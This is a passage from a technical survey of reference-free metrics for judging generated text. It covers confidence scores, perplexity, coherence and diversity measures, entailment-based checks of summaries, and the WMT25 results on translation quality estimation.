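The proof resembles the two-worlds argument. Suppose two accounts of the new labels both fit the facts. Wherever the accounts differ, a two-class classifier picks the label that is more probable under the second account than under the first. It makes fewer errors if the second account is true, but all observations are the same in both cases.

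Realistic accounts can differ in this way too. Imagine a crude classifier that calls a review positive if it contains the word "great". Half of the labelled reviews are positive, and the word appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In a new batch, 84% of the reviews contain "great". Two explanations fit:

- **Label shift.** Customers are happier but write as they did before. In that case 90% of the new reviews are positive (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84), and the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
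- **Covariate shift.** More reviews contain the word, but it is as good a sign as before. In the labelled data, 75% of reviews with "great" were positive and 87.5% of those without it were negative, so the accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with bell curves in place of words, to show that a method that is right under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other. If the classifier's confidence were 0.75 for reviews with "great" and 0.875 for the rest, as calibration on the labelled data requires, average confidence would be 77%. Using that figure to estimate accuracy would mean assuming covariate shift, even if nobody had decided that this was the right assumption.

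If either assumption holds, the analyst can estimate the accuracy. Under covariate shift, the analyst reweights the labelled items so that their inputs match the new ones, which works only if the labelled data contain every kind of input found in the new data. Under label shift, the analyst reweights the labelled items so that each class is as frequent as it is in the new data.

ATC instead assumes that the number of errors above the threshold will still equal the number of correct items below it on new data. Garg and colleagues study a simple model where each item has one reliable clue to its label and one *spurious* clue, which usually matches the label but does not determine it. They prove that the old threshold still gives the right estimate when the only change is in how often the spurious clue matches the label. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable clue becomes weaker in the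 new items.

Logical rules can supply some of the missing information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates the error rates of several classifiers from how often they agree and how often they break rules, such as the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal. If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. Without such rules, agreement alone does not distinguish good classifiers from reversed ones, as with the five judges who all swap good and bad, so the method has to assume most classifiers do better than chance.

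### Token probabilities as a quality score

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. This penalises length, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to only 0.12. A common remedy is to average the logarithms over the T tokens of the output y:

score = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

Averaging also doesn't solve a second problem: a good text may have many equally good wordings. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, give an example from Whisper, a speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese into English. Whisper gave a high probability to "elephants", which was correct, and a low one to "raccoons", which should have been "giraffes". But its probabilities were also low at a point where a comma, "like" and "such as" would all have been fine, because there were several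 good options.

Their remedy adds up the probabilities of all the leading tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 and the rest are negligible, choosing any of the three gives a score of 0.90. In eight translation tests, this method's correlation with quality ranged from 0.22 to 0.42, compared with 0.05 to 0.21 for the plain product. Part of the gain may come from averaging over tokens, which the plain product does not do. The tests measured quality with an automatic, reference-based metric rather than human ratings.

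Wording matters less when a question has only one right answer and it is short. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and 0.72 to 0.83 on the short factual questions of TriviaQA. Nguyen also trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled exam questions to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The classifier did about as well on the exam (0.64 to 0.68) but was almost at chance on TriviaQA (0.51 to 0.56).

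Nguyen wants to use the score for routing, where a small model answers most questions and sends the doubtful ones to a large model. On MMLU-Pro, the small models averaged 35.8% and the large one 78.7%. Sending the large model the 40% of questions with the least confident answers raised accuracy to 55.8%. However, sending it a random 40% would have raised accuracy to about 53%, so confidence contributed only about three points. For program code, the signal ranges from weak to nearly useless. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.54 to 0.57 for gpt-oss.

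Calibration depends on how developers trained the model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied base models, which have only learned to predict text. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled responses that gave the most common answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

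Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that models become calibrated by learning to predict text. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Training should therefore remove the mismatch, provided the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning makes this harder because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written, and calibration did break down in that setting. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses instead of accurate prediction. Most models in use today have had this kind of training.

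A change of language can also worsen calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on maths problems in some languages and tested it in others. Token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a method based on agreement among repeated answers.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence scores

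Companies often *fine-tune* a model, training it further on examples of their own task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines whether confidence scores remain useful after fine-tuning. It covers twelve scores, six models and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

Its measure is the *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR). The procedure discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A is the area under the resulting curve:

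PRR = (A_confidence − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle discards the worst outputs first. A PRR of 1 means confidence orders the outputs as well as the oracle does, 0 means it is no better than random order, and a negative value means it is worse than random.

With two right outputs (quality 1) and two wrong ones (quality 0), the oracle discards both wrong outputs first, so the average quality of the remaining outputs goes from 0.5 to 0.667 to 1 and stays at 1, with a mean of 0.792. Random discarding averages 0.5. If the confidence score discards a wrong output, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the averages are 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. The PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. PRR depends only on the order of the outputs, so, like a correlation, it can't detect a constant shift in the confidence scores, although the study calls this calibration.

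Across the 216 combinations of score, model and task, PRR fell in 112 and rose in 104. These totals are hard to interpret because some scores, such as entropy, are high when the model is uncertain, so a fall in their PRR is an improvement. For one model on translation, the PRR of token probability rose by 0.209 and that of token entropy fell by 0.208, so the totals count nearly the same improvement once as a rise and once as a fall.

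The results for average token log-probability alone are clearer. This table gives the range of changes in PRR across the six models, first relative to the model before fine-tuning and then relative to the model after one *epoch* (one pass through the training examples).

| Task | Change from before fine-tuning | Models that improved | Change from after one epoch | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
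| Translation | −0.10 to +0.34 | 5 of 6 | +0.02 to +0.16 | 6 of 6 |
| SQuAD | +0.08 to +0.63 | 6 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.16 | 3 of 6 |
| GSM8K | −0.47 to +0.22 | 2 of 6 | 0.00 to +0.10 | 6 of 6 |

The large losses on GSM8K are probably not real. Before fine-tuning, a model may just continue the text instead of solving the problem, so its PRR may be meaningless. Some of the untuned models have exactly the same PRR on GSM8K for all twelve scores, with no variation between runs, which suggests their outputs were all equally bad. The losses disappear when measured from after the first epoch, although several of the changes in those columns are smaller than the variation between runs.

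Fine-tuning therefore often improves how well token probability ranks outputs. It can still make a fixed cut-off unreliable, because further training raised the probabilities of most outputs whether or not their quality improved. Between the first epoch and the end of training, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on SQuAD rose in confidence but fell in quality, and only 12% did the reverse. A cut-off chosen early in training would accept many of those worse answers.

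In one case, before fine-tuning, a model answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. Afterwards it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. The study also tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After fine-tuning, average token log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.64, depending on the model. Misconceptions are a hard test for this score because people repeat them so often that the wrong answer can be more predictable than the right one.

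## Coherence, fluency and diversity scores

Some scores use only the generated text. Fluency scores measure how naturally it reads, coherence scores measure how well its sentences fit together, and diversity scores measure how much several outputs differ from one another. Because these scores don't use the prompt, they help only where good and bad outputs differ in the writing itself.

### Perplexity and fluency

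The average log-probability in the previous section came from the model that wrote the text. Perplexity usually comes from a second language model, which reads the finished text without the prompt. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL(y) = exp(−(1/T) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … ])

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Garbled sentences get a high perplexity, so perplexity is useful for checking grammar. Ito and colleagues report that the Scribendi Score, which uses perplexity to evaluate grammar correction, matches human ratings better than traditional reference-based measures.

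A very low perplexity is a bad sign, however, because repetition is easy to predict. Suppose the model gives each token of "It was a fire" a probability of 0.2, for a perplexity of 5. If the text then repeats the sentence, the model may give each token 0.8 the second time. The geometric mean over both sentences is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the perplexity falls to 2.5, even though the repetition makes the text worse.

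Language models do write like this. Those that always pick the most probable next token tend to repeat the same phrases, as Ampel, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large Language Models for Conducting Advanced Text Analytics Information Systems Research*. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which a model wrote five endings for a story about a fire next door. At a low *temperature*, a setting that makes the model favour probable tokens, four of the five were "It was a fire." At a high temperature, one was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Good endings lie between these extremes, so "lower is better" holds only up to a point.

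Perplexity also penalises rare words, including correct but unusual names. A variant called SLOR corrects for this by subtracting each word's log-probability based only on its overall frequency. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable, partly because the models split text into tokens differently.

Perplexity is a weak guide to which of several readable texts people prefer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared them with perplexity scores from 56 language models. The correlation was clearly lower among responses that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop is expected, since correlations tend to shrink when the range of ratings narrows, but many users want a score to help them choose between decent responses.

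Papers sometimes use perplexity instead to measure how well the model under test predicts human-written text. Tevet and Berant note that a chatbot that can only say "I don't know" would have infinite perplexity on any other human reply. This measure is sensitive to a lack of diversity, but it requires human-written text and evaluates the model's probabilities rather than its outputs.

### Coherence

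Developers need incoherent text to train a coherence model, and the easiest way to get it is to damage good text. They take articles written by people, shuffle the sentences or insert one from elsewhere, and train a classifier, without human ratings, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The coherence score of a new text is the classifier's probability that it is an original.

This skill transfers poorly. Ito and colleagues cite Mohiuddin and colleagues, who found that models that did well on artificial tasks of this kind could do badly on generated text, and Steen and Markert, who found that such models' scores had low correlations with human ratings of summaries. A likely reason is that shuffling leaves obvious clues, such as a "she" before the text has introduced anyone. Language models rarely make that mistake and are more likely to drift off the subject or contradict something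 they wrote paragraphs earlier.

Another method turns each of the m sentences into a vector and averages the cosine similarity between neighbours:

coherence = (1/(m − 1)) × [cos(s₁, s₂) + cos(s₂, s₃) + … ]

A coherence score based on cosine similarity between sentence embeddings will flag a text that jumps from canals to cooking. But a text that repeats one sentence ten times scores a perfect 1, and "The canal opened in 1869. The canal did not open in 1869" scores nearly as high, because negation barely changes the similarity.

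The third option is a rubric, a written description of what each grade means, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. People grade texts with it, or researchers train a model on those grades. The Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence, for example, contains English texts that people graded as low, medium or high in coherence. LLM judges can apply the same rubrics more cheaply, but they have their own biases. Rubrics can cover contradictions and drift, which the two automatic methods mostly miss.

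### Four measures of diversity

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. The three outputs "the cat sat", "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain nine words but only four different ones (the, cat, sat, ran), so their distinct-1 is 4/9, or 0.44. The list "gravel Tuesday hum violin seven under maple quick refund" repeats no words, so it scores 1.0, the maximum.

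*Self-BLEU* uses BLEU, the word-overlap measure from translation, but compares each output with the other outputs instead of a reference. A low average score means the outputs share few phrases, so their diversity is high.

The *compression ratio* is the size of a file containing all the outputs divided by its size after compression. If 100 kilobytes shrink to 40, the ratio is 2.5. Compression programs such as gzip store a repeated string once and then point back to it, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Some papers, including *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training data, use the opposite convention, in which a lower ratio means more repetition.

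Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, convert similarities into an effective number of different outputs. Their method starts with an n × n table K that holds the similarity of every pair of outputs, with 1s on the diagonal. The user chooses how to measure similarity, for instance by shared words or by the cosine of embeddings. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy, like probabilities:

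Vendi score = exp(−[λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ]), where 0 log 0 counts as 0

If all n outputs are identical, every entry of K is 1. One eigenvalue is then 1 and the others are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is e⁰ = 1. If all n outputs are wholly dissimilar, K has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Every eigenvalue is then 1/n, the entropy is log n and the score is n. With three outputs, the possibilities include:

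| Outputs | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one wholly different | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
| Three wholly different | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

Length can distort these measures, since longer texts reuse more words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a set of 500 news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62. The first three sentences of the articles had a ratio of 2.37 and so looked more diverse, although the same journalists wrote them. The study recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-BLEU and a count of long repeated phrases together with the length of the texts. When all summaries were cut to the same length, those by language models scored as less diverse than those by people on both compression ratio and self-BLEU.

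A more basic limit is that diversity is a property of a set, so it cannot identify which outputs in the set are good. When a model is asked five times what year the Suez Canal opened, distinct-1 is 0.2 if it answers "1869" every time and 1.0 if it gives five different years, at least four of which are wrong. Scoring each output by how much the set's diversity falls without it would favour the strangest output, whether it was original or confused. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

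### Testing diversity measures against people

Tevet and Berant ran the first systematic test of whether diversity measures capture what people mean by diversity. In one experiment, they varied the temperature of a language model and checked whether each measure rose with it. In the other, crowd workers wrote five replies to the same prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. A good measure should score the varied set higher than the rephrased set. For "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set includes "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful".

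The table shows the range of Spearman correlations over three tasks: ending a story, replying to a comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

| Measure | With temperature | With varied or rephrased content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Cosine of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings of diversity | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

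The content test has only two classes of equal size, so even a perfect measure could score only about 0.87 in the last column. People came close to that on story endings. Distinct-n did best on the temperature test and worst on the content test, which suggests that raising the temperature mostly changes a model's wording.

These experiments used models from 2020 and earlier, but their data are still in use. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes a measure based on the probability a language model assigns to each new output, given the earlier ones. On the three-word prompts, its best task, the measure reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the older Sentence-BERT baseline.

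Writing quality can also skew human ratings of diversity. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so they told raters to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which compares models trained with diversity rewards, suggests that the same effect may have influenced its own ratings.

Bad writing misleads automatic measures in the opposite direction. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had models write sets of four sentences from the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Shuffling the words within each sentence raised distinct-4 from 93.0% to 99.9%. They also tested 12 measures on pairs of sets, using GPT-4o's ratings to decide which set was more diverse. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed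 with GPT-4o on 73.5% of pairs of well-written sets but only 27.6% of pairs of nonsensical or scrambled ones, far below chance. An embedding-based version of the Vendi score agreed on about 80% of both kinds of pair.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues compared good sets only with good sets and bad sets only with bad ones. Embedding measures can also give nonsense a higher diversity score. The average distance between sentence embeddings rose from 27 to 42 when the researchers asked the model for grammatical nonsense. They checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's only on well-written sets, where agreement was 81%.

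The largest comparison so far, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), uses no ratings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues split diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset covers), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of five datasets that differed only in that component, with 10,000 items per dataset, using both artificial vectors and Wikipedia texts. They then checked whether 21 measures responded in the right direction. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, performed best overall.

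Friedman and Dieng point out one reason why averaging over pairs measures diversity badly. If a model has k equally common and completely different ideas, the average difference between pairs is 1 − 1/k, the probability that two random outputs differ. Doubling the number of ideas doubles the Vendi score, but it raises this average from 0.5 to 0.75 when going from two ideas to four, and only from 0.95 to 0.975 when going from 20 to 40.

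### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known finding about diversity in language model output is based on average pairwise similarity. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per model and request. Among the 25 models they discuss in detail, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this sameness an "artificial hivemind" and worry that it could make human thought more uniform.

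Jiang and colleagues mention that responses to unrelated requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, though only as a reference for the scale. A fairer comparison is between responses that express different ideas but answer the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with the original data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using a language model to label the main idea of 100 responses to each of 15 requests. The median similarity between responses with different ideas was 0.70, and 20% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. When they grouped responses by their embeddings instead, the figures were 0.72 and 32%. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so some of the sameness is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

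This high floor also affects the Vendi score. If five responses express five different ideas but every pair has a cosine of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 0.76 and the other four are 0.06 each, so the score is 2.4 instead of 5.

Counting how many responses share an idea is easier to interpret than a diversity score. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, the figure was 90%. Neither paper establishes whether people would give more varied answers, and they might not, since "time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them.

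They also found that embedding measures and idea counts can disagree. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. Either the models mainly varied their wording, or the labelling missed new ideas. The second is possible because the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled.

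*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts distinct answers using a classifier trained to detect whether two outputs are functionally equivalent. If 15 outputs fall into six groups, the score is 6/15 = 0.4. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a classifier of this kind reached an AUC of 0.81 against human judgements, so it makes a fair number of mistakes, but it measures the right property.

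### Where these scores help

These scores are most clearly useful for detecting degenerate text, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. The measure *seq-rep-n*, described in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), is 1 minus the proportion of n-grams in an output that are distinct. If an output repeats a sentence of ten different words ten times, it has 97 four-word sequences but only ten distinct ones, so its seq-rep-4 is 0.90. Ordinary prose of that length scores close to 0. The high score correctly identifies a bad output in this case, because no reader wants the same sentence ten times.

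For stories, dialogue and brainstorming, users often want several different options, so diversity is part of quality. A diversity score still needs a separate quality score. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models produced more varied analogies when the prompt asked for diversity, but the analogies tended to be better with plain prompts.

Diversity also matters for synthetic training data, since a model learns little from many near-copies of one maths problem. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, generated several sets of school maths problems with different amounts of variety and fine-tuned a language model on each. Sets with higher diversity scores led to better accuracy on new problems. But their score is not reference-free, because it measures how well the generated problems cover a reference dataset. Reference-free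 measures can be affected by features that don't matter. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) found that people ignored identical openings when they compared sets of texts, but that these openings lowered the paper's diversity score, DCScore.

Coherence, fluency and diversity scores don't reliably measure whether a factual answer is correct. A sentence with the wrong year can be as fluent as one with the right year, and perplexity helps only if the scoring model assigns the right year a higher probability. Coherence between sentences can't be measured in a one-sentence answer, and a system that gives the same correct answer every time gets the lowest possible diversity score.

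A list of named entities is hardly prose, so labelling Jordan as a person and Paris as an organisation reads no better or worse than labelling both as places. Distinct-1 would penalise a list for correctly including all three mentions of London in a text, and would reward a system for adding names that the text doesn't contain.

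## Checking translations and summaries against their source

Translation and summarisation suit reference-free scoring because the input already contains most of the information the output must convey, so the two-worlds argument is weak for these tasks.

The source can be a better standard than a reference, since references contain mistakes. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that 76.9% of the human-written reference summaries in XSum, a widely used set of news summaries, had at least one word with no support in the article.

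### Models trained on human ratings

The usual tool for checking translations is a regression model, a neural network that reads the source and the translation and outputs a quality score. Well-known examples are COMET-QE, its successor CometKiwi, and Google's MetricX, which works with or without a reference.

These models learn from human ratings, which come in several forms. In *direct assessment*, raters, mostly non-experts, score each translation from 0 to 100. Under *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error. A minor error usually adds one point to the penalty and a major error adds five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 7. *ESA* (Error Span Annotation) combines the two methods by having raters mark the errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

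Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, explain how they built the 2025 version of MetricX:

1. They started with Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters. Instead of generating text, the modified model averages its internal vectors over all tokens and converts the average into a score.
2. They trained it on direct assessment scores from 2015 to 2023.
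3. They trained it further on an equal mix of direct assessment and MQM scores. Each input names the two languages and the type of score to predict.

In the third step, some examples include a reference and others don't, so a single model learns to score translations with or without one. The training data also include artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because the human-rated data contain too few of them.

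On data from 2024, removing the reference made little difference to how often MetricX-25 agreed with people's comparisons of two translations. For English to German, agreement was 54.8% without a reference and 55.5% with one. Without a reference, agreement fell by about one percentage point for Japanese to Chinese and did not fall for English to Spanish.

A reference-free model can still learn from references during training. In *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project on translation for 1,600 languages, five systems each translated two million sentences, and a reference-based version of MetricX scored the ten million results. The researchers trained their reference-free model, BLASER 3, on these scores and 1.6 million human-rated examples, giving it only the source and translation as input. Adding the MetricX-scored data raised the model's average correlation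 with human ratings from 0.53 to 0.55.

### Entailment

A common method for checking summaries uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each article sentence implies each summary sentence. The summary's score is the average of the highest probability for each summary sentence.

Suppose an article reads: "The council approved a new bridge on Tuesday. The bridge will cost £40 million." Its summary reads: "The council approved a bridge. It will cost £14 million." If the highest probability that any article sentence implies the summary sentence is 0.98 for the first and 0.04 for the second, the average is 0.51. The minimum is 0.04, which makes a single false sentence harder to overlook. A sentence that combines facts, such as "The council approved a £40 million bridge", can score low even though it is true, because no single article sentence implies it.

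Real entailment models may not separate true and false claims so clearly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested one on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked the errors. Claims with a marked error had a median entailment score of 0.986, compared with 0.995 for error-free claims. Comparing sentences in pairs found only 64% of the errors.

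The same entailment model did much better as part of a graph that links each claim to the source sentences that support or contradict it. The graph found 92.7% of the errors, and an LLM judge given the same source found 91.5%. The graph also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5 for the judge.

But the graph worked poorly when summaries paraphrased heavily. On a set of summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones. Training may help. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against documents, the graph had a balanced accuracy of 0.62. The published figure for MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of checking, is 0.75. The figures come from different samples, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

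### Comparing answers to questions

QuestEval uses one model to write questions and another to answer them. The first model might turn "£14 million" in the summary into the question "How much will the bridge cost?" The second model answers "£40 million" from the article, and the mismatch reveals the error. QuestEval compares answers partly by the words they share, so the summary's wrong figure can still get some credit because both answers contain "million".

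QuestEval also works in the other direction, generating questions from the article and looking for answers in the summary. The summary doesn't answer "How many councillors voted for the bridge?" or "What did residents complain about?", so these questions lower its score. Since a summary has to leave things out, QuestEval can give less weight to less important questions. The final score combines both directions.

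Errors in writing the questions, answering them or comparing the answers all affect the result. The questions also tend to be about names, numbers and noun phrases, so a wrong verb may go undetected. If a summary wrongly says that the council rejected the bridge, the program may generate the question "What did the council reject?" A model given the article may well answer "a new bridge", which matches the summary.

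### The WMT25 evaluation task

The machine translation conference WMT, which ran the 2012 competition in quality estimation, merged its contests for reference-based and reference-free scores in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 scoring programs on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs. The organisers chose texts for their difficulty, and many were as long as a paragraph.

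The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, checks whether the score matches human ratings on which system in each pair of translation systems is better and how certain the difference is. The item-level measure checks whether the score matches human ratings on which of two translations of the same text is better, or whether they are tied.

One program, included as a check, read only the source text, so it gave all translations of a text the same score. It was right only when the human ratings were tied, which happened in about 19% of pairs. Ordering translations at random would get half of the remaining pairs right, or about 40% of all pairs. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

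| Scoring program | Uses a reference | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word embeddings) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared sequences of characters) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 with a prompt) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
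| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 with the same prompt | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Check that reads only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Large language models were best at ranking systems against each other, even without references. For scoring individual items, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all older baselines that use references. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation.

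Claude 4 ranked systems well, but its item-level result of 0.352 is worse than random ordering. Ties probably explain part of this gap. A model that ranks systems so well is unlikely to get most individual comparisons backwards. More likely, it often gave two translations the same round number, such as 85, which counts as an error whenever the human rater preferred one of them. Averaging over many texts removes most ties between systems. GEMBA-v2 did well at both levels, so prompted models don't always do poorly at the item level.

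Programs that could run with or without references still did better with them. TASER gained one point at the system level and five at the item level, while MetricX-25 gained about five at the system level and two at the item level. The benefit depends on the quality of the reference. In three language pairs, including English to Russian, human raters ranked the reference below several machine translations. YiSi-1's system-level result was 0.16 lower in those pairs than in pairs where the reference ranked first.

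CometKiwi did worse than the check that reads only the translation, so reading the source gave it no visible benefit. This may be because developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on metrics of this kind. However, excluding the systems that might have been tuned raised CometKiwi only from 0.526 to 0.551, while the translation-only check rose to 0.684.

The programs had trouble detecting some errors that were obvious to people. Several systems translated English into Serbian in Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic. When the task was to find Serbian translations that one human rater had scored below 10 out of 100, a second rater reached an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, 55% for CometKiwi and 29% for GEMBA-v2. The programs were also poor at locating errors. The best one had an average F1 of 13% for marking the faulty words, compared with 47% for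 a second human rater.

Other researchers tested for particular weaknesses. In one test, CometKiwi and MetricX often gave high scores to translations that began correctly but continued with fluent, irrelevant text. Another test used sources that did not specify the gender of a person with a given occupation, and compared two translations that differed only in that person's gender. All the programs tested scored the two versions differently on average, with gaps from under 4% to over 100%.

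### Languages with little training data

The WMT25 tests also included 11 language pairs from sub-Saharan Africa. Correlations with human ratings were mostly below 0.4 and only about 0.1 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. chrF, a character-matching score from 2015, did about as well as MetricX-25.

Alastruey and colleagues tested a range of scores on 144 translation directions. They call a language high-resource if at least 50 million sentences with translations are available for it. They also tried multiplying each score by a separate program's estimate of the probability that the translation is in the right language. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings for the best score of each kind.

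| Source and target language | Source only | Source only, with language check | Reference only | Reference only, with language check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource to high-resource | 0.619 | 0.615 | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| Low-resource to high-resource | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| High-resource to low-resource | 0.320 | 0.470 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| Low-resource to low-resource | 0.436 | 0.489 | 0.453 | 0.473 |

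Reference-free scores were weakest for translations into low-resource languages, mainly because they missed output in the wrong language. With the language check added, they did slightly better on these translations than scores that used only a reference. References remained most useful for translation from a low-resource into a high-resource language. When translating Zarma into English, for example, it is easier to compare the output with an English reference than with the Zarma source.

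Across all directions, BLASER 3 with the language check had the highest correlation, 0.523, ahead of every reference-based score. But Meta built BLASER 3 and trained it partly on ratings from the same project, which gives it an advantage on this test. MetricX with the language check reached 0.419 without a reference and 0.505 with one.

In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine reference-free evaluators on even more languages, using professional translations in 41,412 directions. They rescaled every score to between 0 and 1. Professional translations should score close to 1, but in 18.3% of directions even the highest-scoring evaluator averaged below 0.5.

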